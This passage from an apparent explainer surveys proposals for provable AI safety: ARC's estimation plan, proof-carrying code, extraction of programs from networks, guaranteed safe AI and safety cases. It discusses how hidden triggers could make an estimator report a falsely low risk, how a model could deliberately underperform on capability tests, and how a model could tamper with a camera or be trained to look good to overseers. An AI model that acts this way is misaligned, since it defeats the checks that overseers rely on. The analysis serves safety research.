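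But this explains only about five of the trained network's 16 neurons, and the remaining errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no estimate of the network's 95.3% accuracy that is competitive with sampling, and says producing one would be a major breakthrough. Sampling is hard to beat here, since 10,000 runs give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has published the 432-weight network as an open challenge.

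### Facts that are not in the weights

Algorithmic tasks like these avoid what David Matolcsi considers the most serious difficulty for ARC's plan. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of the plan. He thinks the full plan has about zero chance of succeeding, and reports that his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

His central example is that GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason is a fact of American history that is not in the network, so an explanation has to assume it. But if explanations can assume facts, they could also assume that "the model behaves well when asked to", which would defeat their purpose. It is also unclear how deep an explanation should go. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning what connects them. A search that rewards deeper explanations could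 then use up its computation rediscovering gravity and never reach the parts that matter for safety.

The problem extends to anything the model interacts with. If a model uses a Python interpreter or a search engine, its success depends partly on how those tools work. Real user requests also have no formula from which to calculate an average. A second network could generate realistic requests from random numbers, but it would also have learned from real data, so it would need explaining too.

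Matolcsi also objects to the scale of the task. The explanation would have to grow alongside the model from the start of pretraining and be general enough to account for any behaviour that appears later. If a company only fine-tuned an old model, ARC would have missed the training it needed to watch. He also doubts that the no-coincidence principle holds in mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of four there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which every two rows are at right angles. Most mathematicians believe it, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason for it to be true.

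A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conceded part of this, agreeing that any realistic use would have to deal with facts learned from data. By 2026, ARC had a more definite answer. It aims to explain everything the model computes, but to learn facts about the world from samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's personal account of the plan, argues for treating the two differently because training may have shaped the model to look good to its overseers, while data from the world is not shaped to fool anyone unless somebody has deliberately poisoned it.

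A simple case shows what this could gain. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we know the standard deviation but not the mean. We want to estimate the probability of an input above 4, which is about 3 in 100,000, so 1,000 samples will probably contain no example. But we can use those samples to estimate the mean to within about 0.03, and calculating the tail from that estimate gives the probability to within about 13%. The calculation assumes that the distribution stays normal far beyond the data, and that kind of assumption worked badly for Wu and Hilton's bell curve.

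ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. It wants one piece of advice, about as large as the model, that helps answer typical questions about the model. The estimator would work out unimportant details when a question needed them. On this view, "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough to take as given, while "the model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the estimator has to derive it. In principle, this answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line. It also makes the task larger, and ARC has not yet tried it on a network trained on real data.

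### ARC's research plan

Under the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC would monitor training to detect structure as it forms, convert the structure into advice, use the advice to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate.

ARC wants to watch training because the finished weights may not be enough to work out what a network does. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would feasibly reveal no more than running the network, but a record of how each piece of structure arose during training could still reveal what the network does.

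The best current guess is that advice is a kind of compression. AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned by playing against itself, has millions of weights, but a short program containing the game's rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could recreate it. That program would take too long to run, so the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. Qiu and colleagues use a related idea in their bounds, describing a model by how it learned.

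Much of this is still missing. According to the account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Nobody has written down the function that decides what counts as a catastrophe. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for an unusual reason, such as tampering with a camera instead of guarding what it films, but has no mathematical definition of this.

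### How far to trust a low estimate

Researchers can test an estimator on events common enough to sample. They can also plant hidden triggers in a network and see whether the estimate rises. Good results would justify some confidence in estimates for rarer events in similar networks, but would not give an error bound for a new network. For an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, no experiment could check the estimate.

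Like the theorem about random networks, the matching sampling principle bounds only an average error, so the estimator could miss a dangerous hidden trigger in the model from one training run in 10,000. This matters more to a company about to deploy that model than to one that wants to know how its models usually behave.

The risk is greatest when a person or the training process has shaped the network to get a low estimate. A network built to defeat a sound verifier can at most prevent it from proving anything, which alerts the user, whereas one built to defeat an estimator can make it return a falsely low probability. In the example with three conditions, if a trigger that the advice omits links them, the estimate stays at 10⁻¹⁸ while the true probability is one in a million. The last step of ARC's plan encourages this, because training against the estimate rewards any change that lowers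 it, whether or not the true probability also falls.

ARC replies that the advice would record the trigger as it formed during training. The estimate would then be only as trustworthy as that record, and the estimator cannot check whether the record is complete. This approach also offers little protection to someone who receives finished weights from a stranger. For now, a high estimate would be a good reason to investigate a model, but a low one would be weak evidence that a model trained against the same estimator is safe.

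## Proposals to require proofs for powerful AI systems

Some researchers want proofs to become a condition for running powerful AI systems, because tests can miss a weakness that a capable adversary would find. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, compare this to the rule that drug companies must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would make developers demonstrate safety once their systems pass a certain level of risk or capability. Both proposals rely mainly on the programs, machines and world models around a large neural network, and neither depends on proving things about the network's weights.

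### Proof-carrying code

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification, and a computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding the proof may take an enormous search, but checking it is simple. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for mathematical proofs with only 300 lines of code. People would have to trust the checker and the specification, but not the AI system that wrote the program and its proof.

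The plan also covers hardware. Computer chips would run only programs accompanied by a proof that they meet agreed safety standards, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would not act without one. The hardware would have to resist tampering, for instance by erasing its cryptographic keys when sensors detect an attack. The plan would therefore require proofs about the chips and sensors as well as the software.

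Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They think networks are good at learning because training can improve the weights in small steps, while a search through possible programs has no such guide. Once a network has learned an algorithm, ordinary code could run it about as efficiently. A language model could write this code directly, or interpretability tools could extract it from the network.

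Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee safety. Gödel's completeness theorem says that any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find that way. But the theorem sets no limit on the proof's length, so a system can be safe even if every proof of its safety is too long for anyone to check. For example, running a network on every possible input proves how it behaves, but this is infeasible even for the small networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers.

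### Extracting a program from a network

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried the extraction step on small recurrent networks. They used 62 tasks on lists of bits or whole numbers, and left out any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. Their method looks for the smallest network that can do a task and rewrites its weights in a simpler form. It then searches for whole numbers encoded in the values that the network carries from one step to the next.

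For example, suppose the memory takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 0.2 + 1.5k, with k = 1, 2, 4 or 5. The method replaces each value with its k, records in a table how k changes at each step, and looks for a short formula that reproduces the table.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the memory values form four clusters, which represent two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. If c and d are the next two digits to add and b is the carry, the extracted program computes

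new digit = b XOR c XOR d,

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise.

This is the usual column-by-column method of addition. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones outside the test set. They had to do part of this work by hand.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, writing programs from examples, solved 30 but failed on 13 of the tasks the method solved. Some extractions failed because noise in the memory put a few wrong entries in the table, so no short formula fitted. Others failed because the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of whole numbers. Continuous storage is probably the more serious problem for language models, whose activations have no obvious division into whole numbers. *Explaining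 Attention with Program Synthesis*, a 2026 paper, applies the idea to attention, which these recurrent networks lack.

The Dafny proof is about the program. Michaud and colleagues didn't prove that the network computes the same function on every input, but such a proof is unnecessary if the program replaces the network. Replacing the network avoids the main obstacle to compact proofs, which is that a proof about a network has to bound its structureless errors. Extraction discards those errors. For example, if a memory value is 3.21 instead of 3.2, the method rounds it to k = 2, which removes the extra 0.01.

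The discarded parts may have been useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, doubts in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software can outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark called the adder a toy example but used it to support banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds. The adder shows that extraction and proof can work together, but people already knew how to write a program for addition.

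### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a wider family of approaches, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

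One proposed example is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before synthesis. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification requires the system to reject sequences someone could use to make a pathogen. A proof about outputs alone can show that the system never accepts a particular sequence. Proving that accepted sequences never harm anyone also requires a model of what happens after synthesis.

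Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Component | Low level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a black-box simulator learned from data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
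| Specification | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier strong enough from level 8, where it can calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. Their definition of a guarantee also allows estimates that approach a correct bound as computation increases. Such an estimate may be wrong whenever the computation stops, so it isn't a formal guarantee.

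The verifier can examine the AI system itself or each of its outputs. If it checks outputs, nobody has to prove anything about the network, which can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose adding monitors to detect signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system that can take over. They argue that a world model may be easier to understand than a capable network, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

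### Writing down what counts as harm

One possible requirement is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. They could also use a proxy for harm that is easy to measure, but an AI system that optimizes for the proxy may give harmful advice that the proxy rates as harmless.

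Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties but reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. This is true, but a guarantee needs a more complete statement than training does, because developers can correct a training objective after they see it fail. A specification for a dangerous system has to be right in advance, including for situations nobody has seen.

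Their other reply is that some useful properties are easy to specify, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For a self-driving car, for example, it is hard to define the correct reading of every camera image, but a specification for the whole car can refer directly to collisions.

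Gross told AXRP that even a weak specification can rule out a lot. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". The proof also shows that attackers can't run arbitrary code in the browser, because that code could print a document. A proof that unwanted printing is rare would not show this.

For language models, Gross suggested proving that a second model would classify every output as safe. He hopes that a compact enough proof would show why the outputs look safe, and so help people judge whether they are. He wouldn't treat the second model's classification as the definition of safety. But the browser example works because arbitrary code can do anything, including print, whereas harmful advice may contain no sign that the second model would detect. Filan said that a compact proof about a large model would be such a powerful achievement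 that he had become more pessimistic about getting one, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

### How accurate the world model has to be

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

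Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argues that precisely predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state. A project that mapped one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

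One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than researchers had made. A machine can refuse to make known pathogens by checking each sequence against a list, without simulating anybody. This answers the objection for known pathogens, but Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest bounding the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, and a list isn't enough for that.

Martinez Suñe objected that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

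(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε with evidence from observing the world. Hatfield-Dodds therefore thinks a world model only moves the problem, and would rather researchers studied specific threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. However, an attacker needs to predict the outcome of only one plan, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might follow.

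The accuracy of physical theories may be a smaller problem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

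People may be the hardest part to model. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asked how anyone could soundly model human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. This is sound if the set is large enough, but a large set causes the same problem as structureless errors. If the model allows a person to respond to any message by hurting someone, no chatbot that sends messages can be proved safe, and ruling out that response requires a claim about people that nobody can prove.

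### Checking outputs instead of the network

Hatfield-Dodds considers model weights completely intractable to reason about, even in a language model with only a few billion parameters. Scale is a real problem, since automated verifiers are still far from handling language models. He also says that a proof's conclusions are irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. That is too strong for ordinary networks, because a proof can probably bound their rounding errors without much loss.

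Gross agrees that it makes much more sense to prove things about outputs. For a critical system, he would have a general AI model write a smaller program and then verify that program. Dalrymple and colleagues give one example of this approach, translating C software into Rust with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one. The model that writes the translation can be any size, or even hostile, because an invalid proof won't pass the checker.

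This only works for outputs with a precise meaning, such as programs, and not for outputs like political speeches. Hatfield-Dodds also points out that a user can turn an AI system that writes programs into one that acts in the world, by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically. Each action would then need its own proof, based on a world model.

Verified programs may also perform worse than the systems they replace. Filan noted that airliners still have pilots, apparently because people handle some situations better than any program engineers could verify. Gross accepted that some critical jobs may need complicated systems. For those jobs, he would fine-tune and simplify the network, work out how it operates, and then have an AI system write a new version that follows the same principles but is easier to verify. Interpretability would help people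 design the replacement, even if nobody could prove anything about the original.

Gross doesn't expect compact proofs about today's large models as developers deploy them. He thinks such proofs might be possible where the stakes are high enough that developers would change the model to fit the proof.

### What automated proof writing could change

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI are counting on AI systems to write most of the code and proofs. In early 2025, they still had no compelling demonstration of the whole approach. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, was funding projects that could test it.

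Proofs about software are long and tedious, but they usually need less ingenuity than proofs in advanced mathematics. A proof that a program never reads past the end of a list, for example, may have to go through thousands of similar cases. Gross said in the 2025 interview that leading models could already write many such proofs, especially when a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, reported where an attempt had failed. The remaining difficulty was accuracy, because even a small mistake makes a proof invalid, while a program with a small mistake may still mostly work.

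Verifying software has traditionally taken 10 to 100 lines of proof for every line of code. Linux has about 30 million lines of code, so verifying it all could take 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. Human experts could hardly write that much, but Gross thinks AI systems might do it if somebody paid for the computation. He and Rajashree Agrawal were founding a start-up to automate software verification.

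AI systems have since also contributed to research on guarantees for neural networks, by finding the counterexample to a version of ARC's conjecture about mechanistic estimates and helping build the verifier Vibecheck.

Automation reduces the work of finding a proof, but not necessarily the work of checking it. While working on his doctoral thesis, Gross estimated that one proof would take more than 4,000 millennia to check. He blames such delays almost entirely on inefficient proof assistants. He estimates that Coq, which is about 40 years old, has had at most two engineers working on its speed, so there should be plenty of room to make it faster.

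An automated prover might shorten a proof by finding a pattern that people have missed. If the network's errors are structureless, there is no pattern to find, so a faster or better search won't help, and developers have to change the network or accept a weaker guarantee. The length of the proof also depends on the network's design. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 600 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token, so Gross expects a basic proof for it to be about as long as one for a model with 40 billion.

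### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides this claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, which may include tests, expert judgement and proofs. The method is established in other industries, and AI developers have begun to adopt it. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026.

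*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, cites a template for arguing that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks. Such an argument relies mainly on tests of what the model can do, so it fails if the testers don't bring out the model's full abilities or if the model deliberately does badly on the tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues also call for safety cases, but want them to include quantitative guarantees. They point out that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later lowered the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for understanding a system before relying on it, but weaker evidence for requiring formal proofs, because engineers made bridges safer with calculations that Dickson describes as estimates.

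A proof can still strengthen part of a safety case. If an argument has three steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 3%. Replacing one step with a proof lowers this limit to 2%, provided that the proof's assumptions hold. Lowering it further requires better evidence for the other two steps, which may be claims about how people will use the system or what an attacker can do.
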